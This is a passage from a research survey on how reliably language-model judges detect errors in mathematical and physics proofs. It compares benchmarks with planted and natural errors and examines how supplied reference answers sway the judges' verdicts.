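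Wu and colleagues report how often the verdicts matched those of human annotators, who were co-authors of the study, but not how common each mistake is. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp agreed with the annotators on 71% of proofs as a judge and 95% as a translator for the prover, even though it had a reference solution only when judging. The strongest model judge, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 84%.

### Proofs that software can mark

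Formal proofs remove most of the doubt about how to mark reasoning. ProofGrid, the benchmark in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026), uses a small logical language that fits in a prompt. Each proof step names a rule and the formulas it applies to, so a program can find the first mistake.

Their main proof-checking task has 300 proofs, half of them correct, with a median length of 29 lines. A theorem prover wrote 38 of the proofs, and the researchers planted random errors in some of these. Four language models wrote the other 262, which contain the models' own mistakes, so the results mostly concern errors that were not planted.

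The table gives results for eight of the 24 judges. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies and counts, assuming an exactly even split.

| Judge | Accuracy, yes or no | Accuracy when it must also identify the first error | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 94% | at most 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 92% | at most 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 92% | at most 12% |
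| o3 | 92% | 82% | at most 16% |
| o4-mini | 87% | 79% | at most 26% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 69% | 60% | about two-thirds or more |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 60% | 45% | about 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46% | 23% | at most 6% |

The upper bound on the false acceptance rate is as low for the oldest DeepSeek model as for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only because the DeepSeek model rejected 291 of the 300 proofs. Llama-3.1-405B accepted 84% of the proofs. The strongest judges accepted flawed proofs more often than they rejected correct ones, although they rarely did either.

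All three C2-Faith judges also took this test. Because the set is balanced, their accuracies imply a net discrimination of 0.74 for o4-mini, 0.28 for GPT-4.1 and 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-4.1 had scored 0.71 on C2-Faith's single steps, so it often judged correctly whether one step of school mathematics followed, but it was not much better than chance at checking a whole proof in an unfamiliar notation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, scored 0.94 on the same proofs, so the best judges make few errors on short formal proofs.

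Arkoudas and Batzoglou also had their prover write 50 long proofs, of 720 to 987 lines with deeply nested assumptions, and planted exactly one error in each of nine. Claude Opus 4.5 got 69% of the verdicts right, GPT-5.2 66%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and GPT-5.4 48%. All four did worse than a judge that accepted every proof, which would have scored 82%.

GPT-5.4 was 48% accurate, with 26 wrong verdicts. Only nine proofs were corrupted, so at most nine of those verdicts were false acceptances, and it rejected at least 17 of the 41 valid proofs. We can't tell from accuracy alone how many planted errors it caught. If it caught all nine, its net discrimination was 0.37, and if it caught none, it was −0.41. Arkoudas and Batzoglou say it failed to beat random guessing. That is true of its accuracy, but it may still have been better than chance at telling valid proofs from corrupted ones. Even with the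 full counts, nine corrupted proofs would be too few to establish whether it was.

#### Judging one's own proofs

Some of the judges had also written proofs for the main task, so Arkoudas and Batzoglou could check whether they were more lenient toward their own work. They compared how often a judge accepted its own faulty proofs with how often it accepted another model's. (They call the rate of accepting faulty proofs the false-positive rate, although elsewhere in the study a "false positive" is a sound proof that the judge rejects.) OpenAI's o3 accepted its own faulty proofs 33 percentage points more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, while Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its own 10 points less often than o3's.

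Neither difference is statistically significant, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that there is no compelling evidence of bias. But the samples were small, and o3's result (p ≈ 0.07) is consistent with a large effect, so some judges may still favour their own proofs.

They found clearer evidence that models are inconsistent. Models often wrote proofs containing a bad inference, then rejected the same inference when they saw it alone. This is mildly encouraging for people who want a model to check its own work, since the model can recognise at least some of its own errors. But models also sometimes rejected correct proofs that they had written.

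Verdicts were inconsistent even within the checking task. The logical language requires a separate step to turn "not not-B" into "B". GPT-5 rejected several proofs for skipping that step, then accepted another that skipped it in the same way. Catching one error is therefore weak evidence that the judge will catch the next error of the same type.

### Olympiad proofs with marks deducted

Human markers of competition proofs usually award points rather than a plain yes or no, and they deduct fewer for a small gap than for a wrong idea. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors to match such a scheme. They began with model solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, each marked out of 7. For each new proof, they picked a target grade at random and introduced errors into the parts of the solution worth the points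 to be deducted. The most common errors were logical gaps (35%) and misapplied theorems (23%). The resulting dataset, Trojan-Bench, has 48 proofs, each graded by two experts.

Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. Each pair of grades i and j gets a penalty of (i − j)² ÷ 49, so a disagreement of two points costs four times as much as a disagreement of one. Then

kappa = 1 − (total penalty observed) ÷ (total penalty expected if the two graders' marks were unrelated)

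The two experts reached a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time.

Judges that had the reference solution and the marking scheme did somewhat worse. The best was DeepSeek-V4-Flash in its reasoning mode, with a kappa of 0.64 from a single attempt and 0.69 when 16 attempts were averaged. Its averaged grades were within one point of the experts' 69% of the time. GPT-5 reached 0.59 with averaging, and GPT-4o only 0.06. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, no judge had a kappa above 0.53.

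Ospanov and colleagues also had a model defend every possible grade and then repeatedly choose among the defences. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.45 to 0.63 but brought DeepSeek-V4-Flash's only to 0.66. Because the 48 proofs were built on only six problems, luck could explain part of the gap between the best judges and the experts, but not the gap between GPT-4o and the experts.

With the marking scheme, 18 of the 20 judges gave too many points on average, which is the graded equivalent of false acceptance. Out of 7 points, GPT-4o gave 3.1 too many and GPT-5 gave 1.0 too many. Without the scheme, GPT-5 gave 0.6 too few, and several other judges also switched from giving too many points to giving too few.

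A marking scheme can make a judge more lenient. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that weaker judges treat each line of the scheme as a reason to award its points. The gap-filling that Wu and colleagues describe could also contribute, since a judge given the full solution can take the missing argument from it. Several smaller judges, including Qwen3-8B, agreed better with the experts when they had neither the scheme nor the solution.

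### How far to trust planted errors

The main advantage of planting an error is that its location is already known. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, human and AI checkers often disagreed about which step was at fault in physics chains with naturally occurring errors. Planting the error avoids that problem, at least if the original chain was sound and the edit broke it.

The edit does not always break the chain in the intended way. One of Mittal and Arike's example edits changes "5! = 120" to "4! = 24", which is true and is an error only because the argument needed 5!. A judge that accepts it as correct arithmetic has made a different mistake from one that accepts a false equation. Mittal and Arike's evidence that the rewrites broke the logic is mostly indirect. For instance, they point out that all three judges caught 80% of them.

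Ospanov and colleagues checked this more directly. Besides damaging 48 proofs by hand, they had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors automatically to match a target grade. The automatic method works fairly well, since experts who marked 50 of these proofs gave exactly the target grade 67% of the time and came within one point 83% of the time.

In C2-Faith, a different model writes the corrupted step, while the control is the original sentence, so a judge might also react to the change of style without following the logic. Researchers could test for this by having that model reword sound steps without changing their meaning and counting how often the judge rejects them, but C2-Faith does not include this control. In its whole-chain test, the later steps continue from the deleted original, so a judge may notice that two steps conflict without working out which is wrong. The judges may also have seen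 the original solutions in training, because PRM800K is public.

All of these would make planted errors easier to catch than real ones. The localisation results offer some evidence of this. The C2-Faith judges identified the faulty step in 56% to 68% of corrupted chains, while the judges of the physics chains, most of them newer models, averaged 26%. But physics problems may be harder to check, and the experts' labels for them were less certain.

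Planted errors can also be too hard, because someone who knows the proof well can hide a flaw where no ordinary solver would leave one. On proofs from the same competition, the judges' kappa averaged 0.07 lower for errors planted by hand than for errors planted by Claude, so the score depends on who plants them. The mix of errors also matters. If every C2-Faith rewrite had been heavily reworded, o4-mini's false acceptance rate might have been 19% instead of 8%.

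A false acceptance rate measured with planted errors therefore applies only to the method used to plant them. Comparisons between judges may carry over better from one method to another. On olympiad proofs, the judges' results with hand-planted errors and with machine-planted errors had a correlation of 0.89.

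## How well do judges catch errors that arise naturally?

Before researchers can test a judge on mistakes that models make naturally, someone has to find those mistakes, whereas the location of a planted error is already known. Researchers usually collect model-written solutions, split them into numbered steps, and have mathematicians mark the first wrong step or every wrong step. Competent readers often disagree, so researchers need a way to settle disputes, such as adding more readers or discarding the solution. They then compare the judge's verdicts with the experts' labels.

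Those labels depend on the rule for marking errors. Suppose a solver writes 12 × 3 = 38 in one step and then correctly adds 4 to that wrong number to get 42. ProcessBench (Zheng et al.) asked experts to mark only the first error, because people can reasonably disagree about whether the later steps are wrong. Hard2Verify (Pandit et al.) counts any step that depends on an earlier error as wrong, so both steps would be marked wrong.

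In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts read each proof to the end and classify its errors as fatal or recoverable. Fatal errors invalidate the argument, while recoverable ones, such as slips of notation, need only a small correction. Model-written proofs often contain a recoverable error before a fatal one, which a marker who stopped at the first error would miss.

The rule for later steps can't change the verdict on a whole solution, because a single wrong step already makes the solution fail. The rule for small slips can change that verdict, since a proof with one wrong symbol fails under Hard2Verify's rule but can pass under Kong and colleagues' rule.

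### ProcessBench in 2024

The problems in ProcessBench range from grade-school arithmetic in GSM8K to olympiad questions in Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Llama and Qwen families wrote the solutions, and Zheng and colleagues picked equal numbers with right and wrong final answers. Three experts with doctoral-level training labeled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and, if needed, a fifth joined until three gave the same label. The researchers dropped the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed.

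Even these experts hesitated so much over the harder problems that the researchers gave them reference solutions. The first three markers agreed on 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that stayed in the set and 80% of the sound ones. Dropping the disputed solutions makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also makes the test easier than real use, because experts can agree on the errors that remain.

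The labels also show that checking only final answers would miss some errors. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K problems and 52% did on Omni-MATH problems.

Judges had to identify the first wrong step in a solution or say that there was none. On balanced F1, OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9 out of 100, the open model QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5, and GPT-4o 61.9. On Omni-MATH, GPT-4o identified the first wrong step in 45% of flawed solutions and reported an error in 34% of error-free ones. The figures for o1-mini were 75% and 8%. So in 2024, models trained to reason at length before answering were already much better judges than GPT-4o, at least on solutions written by fairly weak models.

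### Olympiad solutions by frontier models

Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify in October 2025 to test judges on solutions from stronger generators to harder problems. They took 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem. The researchers discarded unsuitable solutions, such as those with a few long, dense steps, which left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total. More than three-quarters of these solutions answer open-ended questions, so a judge usually can't rely on comparing final answers.

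Fifty-two people marked the solutions, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each solution took an average of 90 minutes to mark and another 63 to review, and the work took over 500 hours in total. Each solution went through three rounds of review. The markers had the official solutions and could use software, including language models.

If a solver wrote that a second case "follows similarly", the marker had to check that it did. If the proof left out a case, the marker marked the concluding step wrong. The markers labelled 780 steps wrong, and the published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were sound. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote four sound solutions out of 72.

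The judges labelled every step, and a solution counted as rejected if the judge called any step wrong. The last column below, calculated from the published scores, gives the share of flawed solutions in which the judge and the experts identified the same step as the first wrong one.

| Judge | False acceptance rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Right first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% | 14% | 89.7% | 68% |
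| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9% | 19% | 85.7% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 20% | 12% | 83.9% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 30% | 2% | 83.9% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41% | 2% | 78.2% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 2% | 58.9% | 6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84% | 2% | 57.0% | 4% |

The bottom four judges each rejected one of the 42 sound solutions, so they differ only in how many flawed ones they passed. GPT-4.1 passed 126 of the 158 flawed solutions because it marked nearly every step correct, including 86% of the wrong steps.

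Pandit and colleagues examined faulty steps that another lenient judge, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, had accepted. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only a single input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. In both, what the solver wrote may look fine, and the judge has to notice what is missing.

GPT-5 did far better. It wrongly rejected six of the 42 correct solutions, but the sample is so small that the 95% Wilson interval for its false alarm rate runs from about 7% to 28%. It rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but its first objection fell on the first wrong step in only 107. Flawed solutions contain about five wrong steps on average, because later steps inherit the first error, so a judge can miss the original mistake and still reject the solution for one of its consequences.

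#### Why a specialised checker did so badly

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to grade individual steps, scored 78.3 at identifying the first error on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B, a general model, had an even larger drop, from 58.0 to 2.5.

Pandit and colleagues identify leniency as the main cause, as weak judges mark almost everything as correct. This explains Llama's result, since the model passed about 90% of the wrong steps.

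It explains only part of the specialised checker's result. The checker passed 78% of the wrong steps, but it also flagged about 10% of the correct ones. These false alarms added up over whole solutions, so the checker rejected 44% of the sound ones. Pandit and colleagues had already tuned its cut-off score on half of the solutions, so a different cut-off would probably not have helped much. The checker seems to have learned to recognise mistakes in easier work by weaker models, and that skill did not carry over to these solutions.

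#### Newer judges on the same solutions

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, ran newer models on Hard2Verify in August 2026 and reported balanced F1 on individual steps. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 69.4.

Gemini's drop from the 83.1 that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored in 2025 may have little to do with the model, because Wang, Singh and colleagues used a different prompt. Their prompt told judges to report a flaw only if they could tie it to a specific claim in a specific step. With this prompt, gpt-oss-120B scored at most 69.3 on a single run, compared with 74.6 with the original one.

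GPT-5.4, the only new judge also run with the original prompt, scored 85.3, compared with 85.8 for GPT-5. OpenAI's models made no measurable progress on this test between the two versions. One explanation is that GPT-5 was already close to the highest score the labels allow, since some of the remaining "mistakes" could be labelling errors or disagreements about how strict to be. Anthropic's models improved. Sonnet 4.6 beat Sonnet 4's score of 60.4 by almost 11 points, even with the more restrictive prompt.

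Most of these judges' mistakes are still missed errors. Opus 4.6 caught 62.5% of the wrong steps and flagged roughly 10% of the correct ones. Different runs also miss different errors. When three runs of gpt-oss-120B debated their findings, the combined verdict scored 82.3. A majority vote scored much lower because the runs seldom flagged exactly the same step.

### Harder mathematics and a more lenient rule

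Kong and colleagues' test set, VerifierBench, has 888 model-written proofs of problems from undergraduate courses up to doctoral qualifying exams. They filtered out proofs that were too easy to judge by having a smaller model check each one several times and keeping those on which its verdicts conflicted. The error rates should therefore be higher than on an ordinary batch of proofs. These are results for four of the 11 judges, as of July 2026:

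| Judge | False acceptance rate | False alarm rate | Net discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 27% | 21% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29% | 22% | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 6% | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 4% | 0.34 |

GPT-5 passed only 6% of flawed solutions on Hard2Verify, but that doesn't mean GPT-5.5 is a worse judge. GPT-5.5 judged different proofs, the selection favoured hard cases, and judges no longer got credit for rejecting a proof over a trivial slip.

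GPT-5.5 seems to have applied a rule closer to Hard2Verify's. Kong and colleagues reviewed 95 valid proofs that it had rejected and attributed 94 of the rejections to excessive strictness. It treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations and harmless choices of notation as real errors. Some of these false alarms arguably reflect a disagreement about the standard, and a prompt that spelled it out might remove them.

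In 88% of the 112 flawed proofs that the judge accepted, the fault was a bad inference, a false claim, a miscalculation or an incomplete argument.

Kong and colleagues also trained their own judge on expert-marked proofs. It reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it judges the proof correct every time. On 94 proofs held out of training, it detected 85% of the flawed ones with a false alarm rate of 21%, while GPT-5.5 detected 80% with a false alarm rate of 37%. However, those proofs came from the same collection as much of the training material. The specialised checker's results on Hard2Verify are a reason to test this judge on other proofs before relying on it.

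### Research-level proofs

Few people can mark a proof at the edge of current mathematics, so researchers have looked for proofs that someone had already marked. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) built two test sets this way in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*.

**ArxivMathGradingBench** uses papers that mathematicians posted online between 2023 and 2025 and later corrected. Authors can add a comment when they post a new version, such as a note that the proof of Lemma 5 is incorrect. The researchers searched for these comments and checked the results by hand until they had 100 papers with 109 known errors. Unlike everything else in this section, these are mostly errors that people made in their own work.

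The judge reads the whole paper and lists the locations of suspected errors. Eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini together missed about 40% of the known errors. The judge also flagged several places per paper that matched no known error, but some of those may be real errors that the authors never noticed or never mentioned. The set contains no papers known to be sound, so it can't be used to measure a false alarm rate.

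**FirstProofGradingBench** comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research. Four AI systems attempted the second batch of problems, and two or three mathematicians refereed each of the 39 solutions. Barkallah and colleagues left out one system whose proofs were full of errors, then kept only the solutions on which all referees agreed. Of the 16 remaining proofs, 13 need major revisions and three are essentially flawless. GPT-5.5 merged the referees' reports into a list of 24 separate errors, each with the passage where it occurs and an explanation. A judge gets credit for an error only if it finds the error and explains what is wrong.

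The researchers compared a plain judge with their own method, in which a language model first rewrites the proof as a set of small modules. Each module contains its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them, all in ordinary language. The judge then checks each module separately, assuming the results that module relies on are correct, and a final pass determines which of the reported problems are serious.

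One of their examples shows why this can help. A solution to an olympiad problem proved that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma treated this as proof that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. In a long proof the two statements are far apart, and a reader may remember the earlier one imprecisely, but the rewritten version puts them next to each other.

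With GPT-5.5 doing the work in a single run, the results on the First Proof solutions were:

| Method | Share of the 24 errors found | Share of complaints that matched a referee's |
|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 54% | 76% |
| Module by module | 66% | 77% |

Extra runs raised the second method's share of errors found to 71% but barely changed the plain judge's.

The difference in the table amounts to about three errors. If the module method found everything the plain judge found plus three more, chance would produce a result this one-sided one time in four. The plain judge's 54% has a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 72%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the 24 errors come from only 13 proofs. The larger sets give stronger evidence for the method. It did better than the plain judge on the 109 errors in published papers, and on Hard2Verify it found about as many errors with 28% fewer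 false flags per proof.

Three sound proofs are far too few to measure a judge's false alarm rate on whole proofs. A judge that accepted all three could still wrongly reject more than half of sound proofs in general. The set also leaves out every proof the referees disagreed on, and those may well be the ones where a mathematician would most like a second opinion.

Other research-level tests are just as small. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested its step-by-step checker on 21 proofs. The checker failed to confirm three of the valid ones. It also had trouble with flawed proofs whose false mathematics looked rigorous and was unfamiliar to the model.

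### The right step for the wrong reason

Most of these tests give a judge full credit for naming the step that the experts marked. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, found that a judge can do this without understanding the mistake. In a handshake problem, the judge named step 2, as the human marker had, but its corrected solution gave 22 handshakes instead of 12. In a geometry problem, it again named the marked step, but its feedback was contradictory and missed the real error, a misuse of Pythagoras' theorem.

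Tang and colleagues therefore changed the scoring of ProcessBench so that a judge also had to correct the solution and reach the right answer. But they allowed the judge to be one step off in locating the error, because the location is often debatable. If a solver misreads a pattern in one step and applies it in the next, a judge could reasonably mark either step as the error.

The change lowered o1-mini's score only slightly on GSM8K, from 93.2 in the original study to 88.0, but on Omni-MATH the score fell from 82.4 to 38.6. The Omni-MATH drop surely exaggerates the problem, because a judge may understand why a step is wrong and still be unable to solve an olympiad problem.

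Kong and colleagues tested judges more fairly by having a language model compare each judge's explanation with the experts' analysis. This comparison agreed with human assessors 97% of the time. When the explanation also had to be right, GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 73% to 55%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell only from 38% to 35%. It rejected far fewer flawed proofs, but its explanations for those rejections were nearly always correct.

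A judge's reasons for rejecting a proof may not matter to someone who only wants to discard bad proofs, but they matter more if the judge's comments go back to the generator. Wang, Singh and colleagues had a model retry 877 competition solutions in which a panel of judges had found faults. It got 71% right when told only which steps were at fault, and 76% when also given the panel's explanations and severity ratings.

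### Are natural errors harder to catch than planted ones?

Hard2Verify also tested o4-mini and GPT-4.1, two of the judges in Mittal and Arike's test with planted errors. The table compares their results on whole solutions.

| Judge | Errors | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Net discrimination | Right step named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | planted | 94% | 40% | 0.54 | 68% |
| o4-mini | natural | 70% | 2% | 0.68 | 37% |
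| GPT-4.1 | planted | 89% | 55% | 0.34 | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | natural | 20% | 2% | 0.18 | 6% |

Both judges raised far fewer false alarms on Hard2Verify, and o4-mini was better at telling sound solutions from flawed ones there, so detection rates alone don't show that natural errors are much harder. Much of the difference in results probably comes from the prompts, since Mittal and Arike did not give their judges the problem.

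Both judges were clearly worse at naming the right step when the errors were natural. Guessing can't explain the drop, because a lucky guess is more likely on Hard2Verify, whose solutions have fewer steps (about nine, against 13). But Hard2Verify's problems are much harder than the ones Mittal and Arike used, so the comparison can't separate the effect of natural errors from that of difficult mathematics.

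When Tang and colleagues had a model plant errors, it mostly produced basic arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables. They then trained judges to find and correct errors, starting from a model that succeeded 53% of the time. Training on critiques of solutions with natural errors raised this to about 55%. Training on planted errors, with the same problems and solutions as a starting point, lowered it to 49%. Learning to spot planted errors does not necessarily make a judge better at spotting natural ones, so a judge's score on one kind may not predict its performance on the other.

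## Does the judge check the argument or only the answer?

A judge that knows the right answer to a problem can do well on many tests without checking any reasoning. Suppose a solver simplifies 16/62 to 1/2 and 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6s. A judge that checks only the answers will reject the first solution, because 16/62 equals 8/31, but accept the second, because 16/64 does equal 1/4, even though both rely on the same invalid step.

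Researchers can measure how much a judge relies on the final answer instead of checking the argument by scoring it separately on reasoning chains that reach the right answer despite an error, and by controlling whether the judge sees the correct answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (September 2026) does both.

### 237 physics solutions

The researchers started with the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions that are hard for current models. They kept text-only questions that have one exact answer and need several steps of reasoning, then dropped any that were ill-posed, which left 79. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution to every question in numbered steps, and the researchers did not plant any errors in them.

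For each of the 237 solutions, the labels record whether the final answer is right and the first false step, if any. A false statement counted as an error even if the solver later corrected it or never used it, but a plausible claim without a proof did not.

Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all the solutions and GPT-5.5 challenged its labels. Claude gave a final verdict after reading the challenge and a second set of labels that GPT-5.5 had written independently. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. On the solutions that both groups labelled, the physicists and the AI models agreed 95.6% of the time about whether the final answer was right, but only 79.3% of the time about whether there was an error.

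In the final labels, 130 solutions are valid, 83 have a wrong answer and an error, and 24 have the right answer and an error.

Eight judges read the solutions without seeing the correct answer:

| Judge | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97% | 92% | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 62% | 0.528 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 34% | 26% | 0.540 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65% | 46% | 0.595 |
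| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 16% | 0.632 |
| Kimi K3 | 39% | 10% | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 18% | 0.795 |
| Fable 5 | 73% | 4% | 0.844 |

Three of the eight judges scored barely above chance (0.5), including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which rejected 94.5% of all solutions. Fable 5 had a slight unfair advantage because the lead author accidentally consulted it on about three disputed labels, but that is far too few to explain its lead.

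### What changed when judges saw the answer

The researchers then gave the judges the correct answer and told them it was known to be correct. The prompt also warned that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step. Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.796. When the prompt presented the same answer as an unverified proposal, accuracy rose only to 0.712.

The gain looks different when broken down by the three kinds of solution. The table shows the average share of each kind that the judges rejected, calculated from the published rates.

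| Solutions | Rejected without the answer | Rejected with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer (83) | 65% | 95% |
| Right answer, with an error (24) | 52% | 44% |
| Right answer, valid (130) | 34% | 24% |

Giving the judges the correct answer raised error detection by 30 percentage points on solutions with wrong answers. On the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error, detection fell by 8 points (95% interval from a 20-point fall to a 3-point rise), so there is no evidence that the answer helped there, and it may have hurt. The judges became more willing to accept any solution with the right answer, which reduced false alarms on valid solutions and probably made them miss more errors in flawed ones. Among solutions with right answers, balanced accuracy barely changed (0.586 without the answer and 0.597 with it).

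Comparing answers is easy, so weak judges did it almost as well as strong ones. When given the correct answer, Qwen3-32B rejected 96% of the solutions with wrong answers and Fable 5 rejected 99%.

Suppose a program ignores the reasoning and rejects a solution only if its final answer differs from the known one. It rejects all 83 wrong-answer solutions, accepts all 24 flawed solutions with right answers, and raises no false alarms. Its detection rate is 83/107, or 77.6%, and its balanced accuracy is (0.776 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.888. That is higher than the score of every judge in the first table and the average score of the judges that could see the answer.

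The judges did get more from the answer than this rule does. When given the answer, they named the right faulty step in 38% of flawed solutions, up from 26% without it, and the improvement remains after correcting for lucky guesses. Perhaps judges check the steps more closely when the answer shows that something is wrong. But they also named a step after the true first error more often, in 35% of flawed solutions rather than 21%, as one might expect if they worked backwards from the wrong conclusion.

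### Swapping the answer

Solutions with wrong answers may differ from the others in many ways, so the comparison above can't show that the answer itself changed the verdicts. The researchers therefore tested seven of the judges by keeping each solution the same and changing only the answer they told the judge was correct.

In one version, the judge saw 82 solutions with wrong answers and was told that each solution's answer was correct. Its rejection rate was 66 percentage points lower than when it saw the true answer (95% interval 60 to 71) and 39 points lower than when it saw no answer, so losing the true answer explains only part of the drop.

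In 177 of these cases, a judge had named the exact faulty step without seeing any answer. Judges accepted only two of these solutions when told the true answer, but 98 when told that the wrong answer was correct.

The other version used 50 valid solutions to questions that another model had answered wrongly. The researchers told the judge that the wrong answer was correct. Rejections rose by 58 points (45 to 70) compared with when the judge was given the true answer. In 83% of the newly rejected cases, the judge blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning rather than the conclusion. Someone reading those verdicts would think the judge had checked the working and found a mistake.

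False answers misled good judges too. When given no answer, Fable 5 rejected 83% of the solutions with wrong answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 84%. When given a false answer that matched the solution's, they rejected 19% and 27%. Both rates are lower than the 37% that the most lenient of the other five judges rejected when given no answer.

This is strong evidence that the supplied answer changes the verdict, because nothing else in the prompt changed and all seven judges moved in the same direction both times. It doesn't show that judges never check reasoning, since Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than chance with no answer to compare. It also doesn't show how often judges would make these mistakes with a reliable answer key, because the researchers deliberately gave them false answers.

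### Is it wrong to rely on the answer?

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* points out that relying on a trusted answer can be rational. In this set, 45% of all solutions contain an error, but only 16% of those with the right answer do (24 of 154). A judge that learns from a reliable source that the answer is right should therefore consider an error less likely, and it may be sensible to accept a step it was unsure about.

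That argument has limits. The judges had to say whether any step was false, and a step can be false even when the answer is right. More importantly for evaluation, we can't use a score that includes this kind of evidence to predict how the judge will do when nobody has the answer, which is when people most need a judge.

Answer keys can also be wrong. The researchers examined 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 with reference answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense. They used corrected answers in their tests, but anyone using the original key may unknowingly give judges wrong reference answers, as in the swapping experiment. Keys can be incomplete too. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that compared 624 factual answers with reference answers wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references left out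 acceptable answers.

### How much 24 solutions can show

The finding about solutions that contain errors but reach the right answer is much less certain than the results of the swaps. It comes from 24 solutions, and the lead author had to decide where the error was in 16 of them. The people and models who labeled the solutions also knew the correct answers, so they may have missed subtle errors in solutions that reached the right answer.

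Most of the errors mattered little. Eight were in lines of thought that the solver abandoned or later repaired, seven were in side claims, and seven were calculation mistakes that didn't affect the result. Only two invalidated the argument. In one, the question was whether a mute on a violin's bridge moves a certain resonance frequency up or down. The solver answered "down" because the amplitude falls, but the question wasn't about amplitude. The answer was right by luck, because the mute's added mass does lower the frequency.

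When the judges weren't shown the answer, they caught about half of the 24 errors. Someone who only cares about serious errors might not mind if judges ignored many of these 24. We would need far more solutions like the violin one to know whether seeing the answer makes judges miss serious errors.

### Judges that work out the answer themselves

Hiding the answer doesn't always make a judge check the argument, because the judge can solve an easy problem itself and compare. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, studied this with school and competition mathematics. To make 1,001 flawed solutions that kept the right answer, they removed a fact from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or had a model write a circular argument.

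The judges saw no answer key, but each could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. They accepted at most 2.6% of solutions with wrong answers and rejected at most 9.5% of valid ones. However, OpenAI's o1 accepted 75% of the flawed solutions with right answers, and GPT-5 accepted 48%. Fable 5 accepted the fewest, at 17%.

In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution asserts that he has 20 trucks, citing a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation that the solution does not contain. One could defend the grade because the solution does include a valid check of the answer, that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60.

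Results on this test depend on how strictly a study defines a flaw. Sun and colleagues count a missing step as a flaw and the physics study doesn't, so their rates are not comparable. People also struggled with missing steps. The 195 people who took an easier version of the test judged 75% of all the flawed solutions correctly, but they were close to chance on solutions with a missing step.

Sun and colleagues also took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer. Between 50% and 87% of the verdicts changed to rejections, depending on the model. The researchers see this as evidence that a right answer causes judges to overlook bad reasoning. It is weaker evidence than the physics swaps, because changing the answer inside the solution creates a new error. If the last step computes 24 − 20 = 4 and the solution then gives 5 as the answer, a judge that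 checks every step should reject it too.

### Reference answers in other kinds of marking

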